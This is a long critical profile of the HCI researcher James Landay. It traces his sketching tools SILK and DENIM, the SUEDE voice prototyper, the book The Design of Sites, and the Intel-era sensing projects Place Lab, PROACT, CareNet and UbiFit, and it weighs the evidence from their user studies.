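# James Landay: from sketching interfaces at Carnegie Mellon to directing Stanford HAI

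## Career outline and the SILK sketching tool

James Landay is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. His doctoral project in the 1990s, SILK, let designers sketch a software interface and then operate the sketch while it was still rough. He has since worked on website design, activity sensing and learning software. He directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which he co-founded in 2019.

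His official biography, Stanford HAI's *James Landay*, and a profile, Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024), supply most of the dates:

- 1990: bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science, University of California, Berkeley
- 1993 and 1996: master's degree and doctorate in computer science, Carnegie Mellon University
- 1997–2003: professor at Berkeley, with tenure before he left
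- 1998: co-founder of NetRaker, a website-evaluation company that Keynote Systems bought in 2004
- 2003–2013: professor at the University of Washington in Seattle
- 2003–2006: director of Intel's research lab in Seattle
- 2014 to the present: professor at Stanford, after one year at Cornell Tech in New York

Landay moved to Seattle in 2003 to take up both the Intel and Washington posts, according to the University of Washington's *CSE’s James Landay elected to CHI Academy* (2011), and he ran the Intel lab during his first years on the faculty.

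His main honors come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and SIGCHI, its special interest group for HCI. In 2011 he joined the CHI Academy, an honorary group of leaders in shaping the field. The citation covers his design tools and his work in ubiquitous computing (computing built into everyday objects and places), but according to the citation, his most lasting legacy will be the communities of HCI researchers he created. He became an ACM Fellow in 2016, according to Stanford University's *James Landay*, with a citation for the same two areas of work that HPCwire printed in its list of new fellows. He received the SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award in February 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *James Landay Recognized for ACM SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (2024). SIGCHI gives that award for cumulative contributions, influence on other people's work and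 new directions of research.

### Why designers still used paper

Landay built SILK, short for Sketching Interfaces Like Krazy, at Carnegie Mellon. His adviser was Brad Myers, an HCI professor there who has also received SIGCHI's Lifetime Research Award. Stanford HAI presents Landay's 1990s design tools as forerunners of online programs such as Figma.

Designers at the time could use an interface builder, a program for dragging widgets (standard parts such as buttons, check boxes and scroll bars) from a palette onto a screen. The widgets looked finished as soon as they were placed, which pushed designers to settle each one's size, font and alignment right away, perhaps before knowing whether the screen needed it. Prototyping tools such as Apple's HyperCard and Macromedia's Director were better suited to mock-ups, but anything beyond a simple sequence of screens required programming, and many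 designers had trained in art. So they drew on paper, which was fast and let them leave details such as fonts undecided. But paper sketches weren't interactive, so to test one, somebody had to play the part of the computer and swap sheets by hand as the test user pointed at things.

Landay and Myers thought the roughness of a sketch was useful in itself, so a faster interface builder would not have satisfied them. In *Sketching Interfaces*, Landay and Myers (2001) cite Vinod Goel of Berkeley, who watched designers solve problems either freehand or with a drawing program. The freehand group followed a new idea with several variations, while the others mostly refined the idea they already had. Landay and Myers also cite Ying Ying Wong of Apple, whose colleagues kept mistaking early prototypes for finished designs. Wong began scanning paper sketches and scripting their behavior in Director,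 which solved the problem but took a lot of work. Landay and Myers (1995) acknowledge in *Interactive Sketching for the Early Stages of User Interface Design* that this evidence is anecdotal, but Wong's work was the main impetus for SILK.

For that 1995 paper they surveyed 16 professional designers, all with a background in art or graphic design, and 15 of them (94%) used sketches and storyboards early in a project. A storyboard is a set of sketched screens joined by arrows that show which action leads to which screen. Landay's 1996 thesis, *Interactive Sketching for the Early Stages of User Interface Design*, gives a fuller count of 31 replies from a mailing list of about 300 people. All 18 respondents with a visual-design background sketched early, as did 85% of the 13 others, most of whom came from engineering or psychology. The respondents selected themselves, so the survey may overstate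 how common early sketching is.

Half of the visual designers said they avoided software at this stage because sketching was quicker. Only 22% mentioned avoiding premature detail, although that argument was central to SILK's design.

Landay also ran a timing test on a single screen with a scroll bar, a row of buttons, a tool palette and four menus. Sketching it took him 70 seconds in SILK and 53 seconds on paper. Building it in Gilt, an interface builder that came with Myers's toolkit, took 329 seconds, nearly five times as long as in SILK. The comparison favored SILK in that Landay had written it himself. It favored Gilt in that he used a mouse instead of a pen, and the Gilt time did not include finding or drawing icons for the palette. A test of one screen is very weak evidence of how much time a working designer would save.

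### From strokes to widgets

SILK interprets each mark as the designer draws, so even a half-finished screen can respond. It identifies the mark's shape, then its position, and then applies rules about what interfaces usually contain.

A stroke is everything the pen draws between touching down and lifting. SILK sorts each stroke into one of four primitive shapes: a rectangle, a circle, a straight line, or a squiggle that stands for text. It uses Rubine's algorithm, a statistical method that reduces a stroke to a handful of measurements, including its length, the total angle it turns through, the distance between its first and last points, and the size of the box that would enclose it. The distance between endpoints, for instance, helps distinguish a rectangle, which ends close to where it began, from a straight line. Landay trained the program on 15 to 20 examples of each shape, and it gives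 a new stroke the label that fits best.

The method requires each shape to be a single stroke, so it can't recognize a rectangle drawn as four separate lines. It also handles differences in size poorly, so Landay trained it on large, small, very small and thin rectangles as separate classes and then treated them all as rectangles.

Next, SILK compares the new shape with what is already on the screen. It checks whether one shape is inside another, whether they are near each other, and whether they form a row or column of similar items. Containment matters most because many widgets consist of one thing inside another. For example, a button is text in a box, and a scroll bar is a box in a long box.

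SILK then passes the relations to its rules. Each rule has a test, and if the test succeeds, the rule returns a type of widget, a confidence value and a piece of code that makes the sketch behave like that widget. SILK chooses the result with the highest confidence. Landay set these values, which are not probabilities, by hand after some experimentation, giving 1 to the most likely reading and, for example, 0.8 to an alternative reading of a check box. SILK also discards the shape classifier's estimate of certainty once a stroke has cleared a minimum, so the rules treat a barely passable rectangle the same as a perfect one.

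Take a vertical scroll bar. The designer draws a tall, thin rectangle, A. The classifier labels it a rectangle, but A has nothing to relate to and no rule fits, so SILK does nothing yet. The designer then draws a small rectangle, B, inside A. The scroll bar rule has four conditions:

1. A contains B.
2. A is a rectangle.
3. B is a rectangle.
4. A is skinny in the vertical direction.

All four conditions hold, and the rule returns "scroll bar" with a confidence of 1. SILK groups the two strokes, turns them purple and displays the widget's name in a control window. It also attaches code from Garnet, Myers's toolkit, that lets B slide up and down inside A. The two boxes still look hand-drawn. Drawing B before A would give the same result.

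When SILK misidentifies a sketch, the designer can click the right shape or another possible widget in the control window, or press a "New Guess" button for the next-best interpretation. Correcting a shape also retrains the classifier on that designer's way of drawing. If SILK misses a widget because its parts are too far apart, the designer can select the parts and run recognition again, this time ignoring the distance.

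Some errors are harder to undo because SILK feeds each recognized widget back into the search for relations. Two radio buttons in a row become a panel of radio buttons, which is usually what the designer wants. But if the designer draws a check box beside a radio button and the classifier mistakes the check box's square for a circle, SILK treats it as a second radio button and merges the pair into a panel before the designer can correct the error. The control window then offers alternatives only for the panel, which has none, so the designer has to break up the panel before correcting the misclassified shape.

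### Storyboards, run mode and conversion

In the first prototype of SILK, a sketched button could light up under the pen, but nothing happened next, which limited its use. Later in 1995, *Just Draw It! Programming by Sketching Storyboards* (Landay and Myers, 1995) added a way to show what should happen next. The designer copies a sketched screen into a storyboard window, changes the original, copies it again, and draws an arrow from a button on one screen to the screen that should follow.

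Switching to run mode makes the storyboard interactive. SILK builds a table with one entry per arrow, recording the object where the arrow starts, the screen that object is on, and the screen the arrow points to. At each click, SILK looks up the clicked object and the current screen in the table, and displays the new screen if it finds an entry. The storyboard window highlights the active screen and the last arrow followed so the designer can trace mistakes.

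This simple mechanism can imitate behavior that SILK has no code for. In one example, three screens show the same rectangle at three angles, and an arrow leads from a button on each screen to the next screen. Each click appears to turn the rectangle by 60 degrees, although neither SILK nor Garnet could rotate anything.

The drawback of storyboards is that every state needs its own drawing. A screen with five independent on/off options has 2⁵ = 32 states, so showing them all would take 32 screens. Landay and Myers recognized this exponential growth and proposed letting several storyboards run in parallel. They also argued that designers mostly use storyboards to illustrate a few important paths, which is a reasonable answer for early design but not for a complete program.

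Once the design is settled, SILK can replace the sketch with real widgets. The thesis version produced them in the style of Motif, a standard look for graphical interfaces, and by 2001 SILK could also generate Visual Basic code. The designer still had to fix labels, colors and alignment, and programmers had to write the code for what the application did. In 1996 the conversion handled one screen at a time and did not use the arrows. It also ran in only one direction, so a team that edited the converted interface and then went back to the sketch would lose its edits.

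### Testing SILK with designers

For the thesis, Landay tested SILK on six designers and six graduate students who acted as engineers. One designer was a working professional and the other five were design students, most with some professional experience. After a demonstration and a tutorial, which took 54 minutes on average, each designer created an interface to a weather service for travelers and then explained it to one of the engineers. Landay ran the sessions himself. He could not get the kind of pen display he had designed SILK for, so everyone sketched with a mouse.

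The designers spent about 1.5 hours on the task and produced an average of two designs each, with five or six screens per design. Five of the six joined their screens with arrows. The sixth, who had struggled with the mouse throughout the tutorial, began the task on paper and ended with two unconnected screens. Five of the six designers named storyboarding as SILK's advantage over Director and HyperCard.

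The discussions with the engineers mostly went well. Half of the designers changed their work during the discussions, and one of them, told that a design needed too many clicks, cut it from five screens to three in under five minutes. The designers rated SILK's performance at 6.2 out of 10. A main complaint was about its user interface, particularly selecting and moving objects.

Recognition was the weakest part, and the three rates that Landay reports do not measure the same thing:

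| What SILK had to recognize | Average rate | What counted as an error | What did not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing gestures, such as an X to delete | 89% | Gestures that SILK could not classify | Gestures that it classified wrongly |
| Primitive shapes | 93% | Shapes that the designer corrected | Wrong or unrecognized shapes that the designer left alone |
| Widgets | 69% | Guesses that the designer changed or broke up | Widgets for which SILK offered no guess |

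A 93% success rate on individual shapes does not by itself explain why SILK identified widgets correctly only 69% of the time. A button or a scroll bar consists of two shapes, and SILK had to get both right to identify the widget. If it got each shape right 93% of the time, and errors on the two shapes were independent, it would get both right about 86% of the time (0.93 × 0.93), which is 17 points above the observed rate.

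The 93% figure is an upper bound, and may be well above the true rate, because it counts only the errors that designers corrected. They drew 554 shapes during the task and made only 42 corrections, although SILK failed to recognize 124 shapes. One designer corrected nothing and so scored 100%, even though SILK failed to recognize 12 of 55 shapes. Many of the unrecognized marks were stray dots from clicks that missed their target, which SILK did not need to recognize. Still, if the true rate for shapes that belonged to widgets was nearer 83%, shape errors could account for the whole shortfall, because 0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69. Landay's logs do not record what the designers meant to draw, so they are not enough to determine the true rate.

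The 69% is uncertain too. One designer accounted for 26 of the 46 widget errors, because he or she repeatedly broke up text fields to move the text inside them and took buttons apart to stop them responding to clicks. Many of those guesses were presumably correct. The other designers left 68 of SILK's 88 guesses in place, or 77%. But the rate excludes the many widgets that SILK missed entirely, and counting them would lower it. Designers asked for a guess 33 times and got one 15 times. Some had drawn buttons wider than the rules allowed. Others had drawn round buttons, which had no rule until Landay added one after the third session, so the last three designers used slightly different software from the first three.

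Landay called the figure "not good enough" and suggested that, if recognition could not improve, designers might do better to tell the program what each widget was. Similarly, by the end of the session one participant "just wanted to grab widgets from a palette", which is how the interface builders worked.

Six people are enough to expose faults of this kind and to show that designers can learn the tool in about an hour and produce sketches that run. But the sample is too small to estimate how often that would happen. Landay judged five of the six effective, and even if they had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would extend from about 36% to over 99%.

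Nobody did the same task with another tool, a gap that more sessions would not have fixed. Landay took the variety of designs as a sign that SILK supported creativity, but the same people might have produced just as much variety with a pencil. The test therefore cannot show that SILK led to better, faster or more varied design than paper or Director. It also cannot separate the value of the storyboards from that of the recognizer, which sometimes got in the way. Landay listed experiments that would answer these questions, including comparisons of SILK with paper, with Director, and with a version that had no recognition. Five years later, *Sketching Interfaces* still relied on the test with the original six designers, and researchers at Berkeley had moved on to DENIM, a sketching tool for websites.

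## Berkeley: tools and a book for designing websites

Landay taught at Berkeley from 1997 to 2003. His research group built tools for people designing websites, and he co-wrote a handbook for them. According to its opening chapter, *Customer-Centered Web Design* (van Duyne, 2002), organizations were building interactive interfaces to their products for the first time, and a site put together in a hurry had almost no chance of being both compelling and easy to use.

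### DENIM and SUEDE

The group's main tool for the web was DENIM, which James Lin, Mark Newman, Jason Hong and Landay presented in 2000. It grew out of a study of working web designers, who planned their sites at three levels:

- the site map, which shows all the pages and how they connect
- the storyboard, which shows the pages a visitor passes through to get something done
- the individual page, with its text, pictures and controls

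The designers sketched at every level, from the site map to the storyboard to individual pages. On paper these are separate drawings, so a change to one leaves the others out of date. DENIM keeps them on a single canvas, where the designer zooms in from the site map to the storyboard, and then to a page large enough to draw on. All three are views of the same drawing, so a page added to the site map also appears in the storyboard.

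To make a link, the designer draws an arrow from a mark on one page, such as a handwritten word, to another page. In run mode, DENIM shows one sketched page at a time, and clicking the mark opens the linked page.

DENIM recognizes much less of the drawing than SILK did. SILK had to identify two boxes as a scroll bar before it could make them scroll, whereas a link in DENIM can start from any mark, whatever it depicts. This suited the web of 2000, where visitors mostly clicked from page to page, and it avoided the recognition errors that had annoyed SILK's test users. However, a sketched check box stays a drawing unless the designer draws a second page with the box ticked.

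Landay and his colleagues called this kind of software an informal interface. It accepts sketches, speech or handwriting and leaves them ambiguous instead of formalizing them at once. They argued that it encourages designers to explore several ideas before working one out in detail.

Seven professional designers tried DENIM in an informal evaluation. They liked the idea and said they would want a tool of this kind for their own projects. Their interest is only weak evidence that DENIM would lead to better sites or faster design.

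The group took the same approach to voice interfaces. *SUEDE* (Klemmer, Sinha and colleagues, 2000) describes a tool that lets a designer test a voice interface before any speech recognizer exists, by playing the part of the recognizer. The designer records the computer's prompts and links them into a flowchart, with an expected reply on each link. During a test, SUEDE plays a prompt, the participant answers aloud, and the designer clicks the reply that fits. If the participant says "I'd like to write an email please", the designer clicks "Send email" and SUEDE plays the next prompt. SUEDE also records the answers, so the designer can see which phrasings a real recognizer would have to accept.

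A human listener makes few mistakes, so SUEDE can add some. The designer sets an error rate, and for that share of clicks SUEDE substitutes another reply chosen at random. A participant who asks for a flight on Thursday may then hear about flights on Tuesday, and the designer learns how people try to recover. This is a rough imitation, because real recognizers are more likely to confuse words that sound alike. The team interviewed six professional speech designers, and *SUEDE* (Sinha, Klemmer and colleagues, 2001) reports tests of two early prototypes with fifteen users. The 2000 paper notes that two existing tools for building speech interfaces could not analyze test data, but it reports no trial of SUEDE against either.

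### The Design of Sites

Douglas van Duyne, Landay and Hong also based the design process in their handbook on Newman's study of web designers, according to O'Reilly's *Acknowledgments*. They published the first edition of *The Design of Sites* (2002) in July of that year, but InformIT's *The Design of Sites* (2003) gives the copyright date as 2003, so researchers often cite the book with that year. The second edition (2006) came out in December and runs to 1,024 pages. It has 107 design patterns, 17 more than the first.

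A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring design problem. The architect Christopher Alexander developed the idea in the 1970s for buildings and towns. Landay (2024) uses Alexander's beer hall as an example in *Design Patterns*, a lecture to Stanford students. The beer hall belongs to a larger pattern, a center for public life, and needs a smaller one, alcoves where groups can sit apart.

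For each pattern, *The Design of Sites* first shows a screenshot of a real site and gives background on where the pattern applies. It then states the problem, discusses the competing demands, gives a short solution with a hand-drawn diagram, and lists related patterns.

Process Funnel (pattern H1), for example, covers tasks that customers complete in steps. Stray links and extra questions draw people away before they finish. Van Duyne and the coauthors recommend two to eight steps, a progress bar, and the removal of navigation bars and other links that don't help with the task. The logo, colors and fonts should stay the same so that customers know they haven't left the site. Extra help should open in a small window on top of the page. The site should also store what customers type, because many press the Back button to correct an earlier answer. The authors give no data for the limit of eight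 steps, and their examples are screenshots from Dell and Half.com.

The letter H stands for a group of patterns on completing tasks. O'Reilly's *Part II. Patterns* explains that the groups run from whole types of site down to parts of a page, and that each pattern refers to related ones in other groups. Process Funnel, for example, refers up to Personal E-Commerce (A1) and down to Preventing Errors (K12). The authors cared more about these connections than about the separate entries, and in *The Design Of Sites Author Interview* they call individual patterns "only marginally useful" by themselves.

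Landay's lecture shows how the patterns combine in a purchase on Etsy, an online marketplace:

1. **Shopping Cart (F3).** The customer sees what is in the cart and a large "Proceed to Checkout" button. Landay's criticism is that finding the shipping cost takes another click.
2. **Sign-In/New Account (H2).** The site has to deal with customers who have no account, have forgotten their password or are using a new device.
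3. **Process Funnel (H1).** The customer chooses a shipping address, in step 1 of 3. The tab rows and impulse buys have gone, and the only navigation leads to the next step.
4. **Order Summary (F7).** The last step shows the order again, with the same total as in the cart. The customer can still change the shipping and billing details before pressing "Place your order".

The checkout steps together follow a larger pattern, Quick-Flow Checkout (F1).

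Designers cannot tell from patterns alone which solution suits a particular site. Landay illustrates this with a designer, John, who has to list the businesses near an address. John sketches one version with an alphabetical list and another that groups businesses by what the visitor may want to do next. Five people try both versions on paper while a colleague acts as the computer. The alphabetical list has over 500 entries, and several people don't notice that it scrolls. Three people looking for sushi consider only names that include the word "restaurant" and miss a place called Daigo. In the grouped version, three people reach Daigo in two clicks, and the other two ask for a list of Japanese restaurants. John keeps the grouped version and adds to it.

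When the interviewer raised the concern that the web was too young in 2002 for a catalog of best practice, the authors replied that visitors had already formed habits. They cited a study by psychologists at Wichita, who gave people a blank grid and asked where they expected to find the parts of a web page. People put navigation bars at the top and left, and search forms at the top or top right. The authors added that patterns and expectations shape each other. That is a good reason to follow a convention, but it also means a layout can become standard because it is common, even if a better one exists.

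### How reviewers and the authors made the case

In *Book Review*, written for the programming site ADTmag, Stephens (2007) called the book's second edition "something of a website designer's dream" and praised it for cataloging so many different designs. Stephens compared the look of its thin, color-coded pages to a Sears catalog and warned that the dry style might become trying. The research review *Pattern Languages in HCI* (2006) lists the book as an example of pattern work in web design.

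The publisher's page, InformIT's *The Design of Sites* (2007), has warmer praise, which the publisher selected. Pawan Vora, an information architect, promises that the patterns will cut design effort by at least 50 percent, but gives no measurement. A trial comparing teams that used the patterns with teams that did not would be a much better test than these opinions.

In van Duyne, Landay and Hong's *The Design of Sites*, the authors' own evidence is mostly about the value of testing sites on customers, which was also the business of Landay's company, NetRaker. According to Stanford HAI, NetRaker provided web-based systems for evaluating and improving the design and navigability of websites. An author note in the book lists van Duyne as NetRaker's co-founder, president and chief executive. A later note, in the 2006 edition, lists van Duyne as a senior director at Keynote Systems, which had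 bought NetRaker by then.

The book's most persuasive example is a health site that was selling well. Everyone on the authors' research panel liked the site and thought it looked easy to use, but only 30 percent could find products for the common cold when asked to. Watching people use a site can therefore reveal problems that asking for their opinion misses. The authors also called the result a direct causal link to lost revenue, but they had measured failed searches, not lost sales, and they don't give the size of the panel.

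The book's financial claims are weaker. It cites research by NetRaker, a company that two of its authors founded and that sold tools for raising customer satisfaction, for the claim that a 5 percent rise in satisfaction can lead to at least 25 percent more revenue. Such a correlation could also arise because companies with better products have happier customers and higher sales. The book also reports that IBM's online sales rose 400 percent in the week after a redesign, but it doesn't say what else changed that week.

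### Balsamiq, Figma and Canva

Stanford HAI wrote in 2024 that the design tools Landay developed in the 1990s "presaged" Balsamiq, Figma and Canva. Landay's tools did come first. He and Myers published SILK in 1995, and DENIM followed in 2000. Balsamiq appeared in 2008 and Canva in 2013, and Figma was released to the public in 2016.

Figma, Balsamiq and Canva vary a lot in how closely they resemble Landay's tools. In Figma a designer can link an object on one screen to another screen and then play the result, much as in SILK's storyboards. Balsamiq's mock-ups look hand-drawn on purpose, which keeps attention on the structure of a design, as Landay wanted. But its users assemble them from ready-made parts, the method that SILK was supposed to replace. Canva is mainly for making graphics from templates and has little in common with either of Landay's tools.

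None of this establishes influence. Evidence could be a statement by a product's makers, a citation in their papers or patents, or a developer who had moved from Landay's group to the company, but Stanford HAI's article offers none of these. The similarities could also have come from common sources, since HyperCard let people link screens before SILK existed and designers had long sketched on paper. Influence is documented within Landay's own circle, where Klemmer and colleagues cite SILK's conversion of sketches into working interfaces as a model for what SUEDE might later do.

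In the same article, Michael Bernstein, a Stanford colleague of Landay's, makes a broader claim, crediting Landay with a user-centered method for developing design tools that has become the dominant way of designing interactive systems of all kinds. Landay may well have helped spread that method, but he did not originate it. His own book dates user-centered design to the 1980s, and the SUEDE paper cites work from 1983 for the cycle of designing, testing and revising.

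Current AI models can also turn a sketch into a working interface, but they work very differently from SILK. SILK used rules that Landay had written by hand for each widget. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, instead learns from many examples and writes code for the whole page directly from a picture of the sketch.

Ryan Li, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang tested ten of these models in *Sketch2Code* (2025) and found that even the best had trouble interpreting rough sketches accurately. All ten predate 2025, so their scores don't show what the latest models can do. A more lasting finding is that professional interface designers preferred models that asked questions about the sketch to models that waited for corrections. SILK guessed and let the designer correct it, while DENIM mostly left the marks as drawn. A model that asks about an unclear mark doesn't have to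 guess, but the page it then produces looks finished, which Landay and Myers had wanted to avoid early in a design.

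## Sensing, behavior change and learning: Intel, Washington and Stanford

At Berkeley, Landay built tools for website designers. After moving to Seattle in 2003, he turned to ubiquitous computing, in which sensors in phones, household objects and rooms let software respond to what people do. The Intel lab he directed until 2006 was affiliated with a university and researched new technology and uses for ubiquitous computing, according to a biography on Stanford's Rising Stars 2017 website.

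Stanford HAI credits several of the lab's projects to Landay's team or leadership, but the papers show that his part in them varied:

| Project | Purpose | Landay's role |
|---|---|---|
| PROACT (2004) | Recognizing household activities from the objects a person touches | Lab director, not among the seven authors |
| CareNet Display (2004) | Showing relatives how an older person's day is going | Lab director, thanked by the three authors |
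| Place Lab (2005) | Locating a phone or laptop from nearby radio signals | Lab director, not among the 14 authors |
| UbiFit (2007–2008) | Encouraging exercise | Co-author, listed last |

Computer science papers often list the senior researcher last, though this is only a convention. A director can also shape projects without writing the papers, but the papers' authors did most of the design and testing of the first three systems.

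### Place Lab

GPS receivers need a clear view of the sky, so they work badly indoors, where most people spend most of the day. Place Lab relied on radio signals that were already there. LaMarca, Chawathe and colleagues (2005), in *Place Lab*, use the word "beacon" for any fixed transmitter with its own identifier, such as a Wi-Fi access point or a cell tower. A device running Place Lab estimates its position in three steps:

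1. It listens for the identifiers of nearby beacons.
2. It looks up the beacons' positions in a map stored on the device.
3. It combines those positions into an estimate of its own. The simplest method finds where the beacons' ranges overlap. A particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once and favors those that fit the signals, is about 25% more accurate but needs more computing power.

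Most of the map came from war-driving, a hobby in which people drive around with a laptop and a GPS receiver and record which access points they detect and where. Hobbyists had pooled their records online, which gave Place Lab the estimated positions of about 2.2 million beacons.

To measure accuracy, the researchers drove around each of three parts of the Seattle area for an hour. They used half of each recording to locate the beacons and the other half to compare Place Lab's estimates with GPS. Coverage is the share of time that Place Lab could produce a new estimate.

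| Area | Median error, Wi-Fi only | Coverage, Wi-Fi only | Median error, cell towers only | Median error, both | Coverage, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown Seattle | 20.5 m | 100% | 107.2 m | 21.8 m | 100% |
| Ravenna (residential) | 13.5 m | 90.6% | 161.4 m | 13.4 m | 100% |
| Kirkland (suburban) | 22.6 m | 42.0% | 216.2 m | 31.3 m | 100% |

Wi-Fi was far more accurate than the cell towers, which provided coverage where Wi-Fi was unavailable. In a separate test, an immunologist, a homemaker and a retail clerk carried receivers through parts of their normal days. GPS worked an average of 4.5% of the time, Wi-Fi 94.5% and cell towers 99.6%.

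Only three people took part, but the gap is so large and its cause so clear that more participants would be very unlikely to reverse it. The accuracy figures are less reliable. The researchers needed GPS as their reference, so they kept to streets where it worked. The table therefore doesn't show how accurate Place Lab was indoors, where it had its main advantage over GPS. The researchers also used the same drive to locate the beacons and to run the test, whereas ordinary users would have depended on the hobbyists' rougher map.

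Place Lab was free, open-source software, with about 500 downloads a month in late 2004. It could supply a test user's real position to Topiary, a Berkeley tool by Yang Li, Jason Hong and Landay for prototyping location-based applications. Otherwise, as in SUEDE, a designer stands in for the missing technology, here by clicking the user's position on a map.

Stanford HAI also writes that the lab's location software became the basis for similar software on early smartphones. The Place Lab paper won a 2016 Test of Time award from SIGMOBILE, the ACM's group for mobile computing, according to LaMarca and colleagues' publication page. The award is good evidence of lasting influence on research, but it doesn't show that the software was used in any particular phone.

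Privacy shaped Place Lab's design from the start. Cell-phone companies calculated a customer's position on their own networks, whereas a Place Lab device calculated its own position and let the user decide whether to share it. But LaMarca and colleagues acknowledged several remaining privacy problems. Phones still reported to the cell network. Downloading the map of a single neighborhood revealed roughly where a user was, so it was safer to download a whole country. The owners of access points, who had not agreed to appear on a map, might also object. To address this, the researchers suggested scrambling the identifiers in the database so that only a device within range of an access point could look it up.

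### Supporting older people at home

Caregivers often keep track of whether an older person is still washing, cooking and taking medicine. Philipose, Fishkin and colleagues (2004), in *Inferring Activities from Interactions with Objects*, tried to detect such activities automatically. They stuck 108 battery-free radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags on things around a house. The person wore a glove with a tag reader in the palm.

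Their program, PROACT, treats an activity as a series of stages, each with a list of likely objects. To make tea, for example, a person boils water, steeps the tea and perhaps adds milk, sugar or lemon. A programmer describes the stages in plain English, much like a recipe, and PROACT estimates how likely each object is by counting web pages:

probability of object = pages that mention both the activity and the object ÷ pages that mention the activity

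If 1,000 pages mentioned making tea and 300 of them also mentioned sugar, the estimate for sugar would be 0.3. PROACT then works out which activities best explain the sequence of objects the person touches. When someone enters the bathroom and turns on the light, four activities fit equally well until that person picks up a toothbrush.

Fourteen adults aged 25 to 63 each did 12 of 14 everyday tasks in the house, with nobody watching. PROACT detected 128 of the 175 activities they did (73%), and 128 of its 146 reports were correct (88%). It did worst on washing, detecting only three of nine cases, because water and metal interfere with the tags. Its models also used a length of about 20 seconds for each stage of an activity, so when someone put water on to boil and did something else while it heated, PROACT stopped tracking the drink preparation and sometimes reported an activity that never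 happened.

These results are for healthy adults and nearly perfect sensing. The glove beeped whenever it read a tag, and the researchers asked participants to touch the object again if they heard nothing. People with early dementia, the intended users, might not touch it again or might not wear a glove at all. The lab also built a bracelet version, which Fishkin, Philipose and Rea (2005) describe in *Hands-On RFID*.

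The CareNet Display, a touch screen in a wooden picture frame, showed relatives a photograph of the older person surrounded by icons for meals, medications, outings, activities, mood, falls and appointments. Touching an icon brought up the details. In *The CareNet Display*, Consolvo, Roessler and Shelton (2004) describe testing it for three weeks at a time with four people aged 80 to 91 and nine of their sons and daughters, who had the displays in their homes.

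In this test, the researchers phoned the older people or their caregivers three to six times a day and updated the displays by hand instead of using sensors. This let them study the display before reliable sensors existed, but it also gave relatives better information than sensors might have. Several relatives wanted to know what their mother had knitted and for whom, which a tag on the knitting needles could not have detected.

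Most of the relatives reported less stress, and none reported more. One family noticed that their mother, who had diabetes and mild dementia, was eating the same thing every day, and began helping with the shopping. All nine said they would use such a display if given one, and most said they would buy one at an affordable price. There was no comparison group, and three weeks is short enough that novelty could explain some of the enthusiasm. Reder, Ambler and colleagues later ran a pilot with sensors in older people's homes, described in *Technology and Long-term Care (TLC)* (2010).

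The older person chose which relatives could see which kinds of information, and could withhold any single update. Nobody used either control during the test, but both the older people and their relatives wanted them. Afterward, some of the older people named someone they would not want to include, such as an alcoholic grandson.

The icons had a more dangerous fault. Red meant something had gone wrong, black meant all was well, and gray meant the system had no information. Most relatives looked only for red, so if a sensor broke, they could have assumed all was well.

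### UbiFit

UbiFit combined sensing and display to encourage exercise. Sunny Consolvo led the work with Landay and others at Intel and Washington. Houston, an earlier system by Consolvo, Landay and two colleagues, let small groups of friends share their step counts by phone. Because it counted only steps, its users felt that it discouraged other kinds of exercise. Consolvo, McDonald and colleagues therefore designed UbiFit to recognize several kinds, as they describe in *Activity Sensing in the Wild* (2008).

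The user wore a pager-sized device at the waist. It had about eight sensors, including a microphone, but UbiFit used only two: an accelerometer, which measures movement in three dimensions, and a barometer, which measures air pressure. The device calculated summary figures from their readings, such as the average and range, and passed these to its classifiers.

The classifiers were boosted decision stumps. A stump is a single test, such as whether one of the figures exceeds a threshold. One test is weak evidence of what a person is doing, so boosting combines many and gives more weight to the more useful ones. The researchers had trained the classifiers to recognize walking, running, cycling, and the use of an elliptical trainer or stair machine. Four times a second, the device sent the phone a likelihood for each activity, and the phone smoothed these into entries such as "a 22-minute walk".

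The phone's wallpaper showed a garden. A walk of at least ten minutes added a sunflower, and a run or bicycle ride added a pink flower. Yoga added a white flower and weight lifting a blue one, but the user had to enter these activities by hand. A large yellow butterfly appeared when the user met the weekly goal, and small white ones marked earlier successes. After an idle week the garden was empty but still green, because the designers wanted to reward exercise without punishing inactivity.

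Six women and six men aged 25 to 35 used UbiFit for about three weeks, with no comparison group. Of the 532 activities recorded, the device detected 207 and the participants entered 325 themselves. The participants deleted another 23 activities that the device had detected.

Participants left 77% of the 207 detected activities unchanged, which is about 69% of all 230 detections. As with SILK's widgets, an uncorrected guess was not always right. One participant left four hilly walks labeled as stair-machine sessions because the walks had felt like using one. It is also unclear how much the device missed. Participants entered 115 walks by hand, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier had failed, the battery had died or the person had left the device at home.

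Cycling caused most of the trouble, accounting for 70% of the deleted entries and 45% of those that participants changed to another activity. But participants' reactions to a false report of cycling depended on what they had really been doing. One was delighted when the device recorded housework as cycling and awarded flowers for it. Another trusted the device less after it recorded driving a car as a bicycle ride. Both are the same mistake in standard error statistics. Missed walks were the other serious problem, and one woman said that entering them by hand "felt like cheating".

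Consolvo and colleagues concluded that designers should let people add, change and delete entries, which most commercial products did not allow. Such editing works well when the record is private. They cautioned that they had not studied systems that share data or encourage competition, where people have a reason to log runs they did not take.

Most participants found the garden motivating, but the trial had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that the garden made them exercise more. A second trial, *Flowers or a Robot Army?* (2008), compared versions of the system. Consolvo, Landay and colleagues had 28 people use UbiFit for three months over the winter holidays. Some had the complete system, some had it without the garden and some had it without the worn device. People with the garden stayed as active as before, while activity fell significantly among those without it. This is the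 best evidence that the display itself helped, although each group had only about nine people. The garden also reminded people to record their exercise, so some of the difference may be in how much they recorded rather than how much they exercised. The paper received a ten-year impact award in 2018, according to Consolvo.

### UbiFit and the Fitbit

UbiFit dates from the second half of the 2000s, based on Intel's 2007 poster *UbiFit Garden* and the two trials from 2008, though Stanford HAI places it in the early 2000s. HAI also calls it a precursor of the Fitbit and the Apple Watch, and it did come before both. Fitbit announced its first tracker in September 2008 and began shipping it in 2009, and the Apple Watch followed in 2015.

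The same article describes the sensing wrongly. It says that UbiFit and other Intel systems located people relative to Wi-Fi access points and used machine learning to tell whether they were running, cycling or climbing stairs. UbiFit recognized activities from movement and air pressure. The article seems to have merged UbiFit's method with that of Place Lab, which used Wi-Fi positioning.

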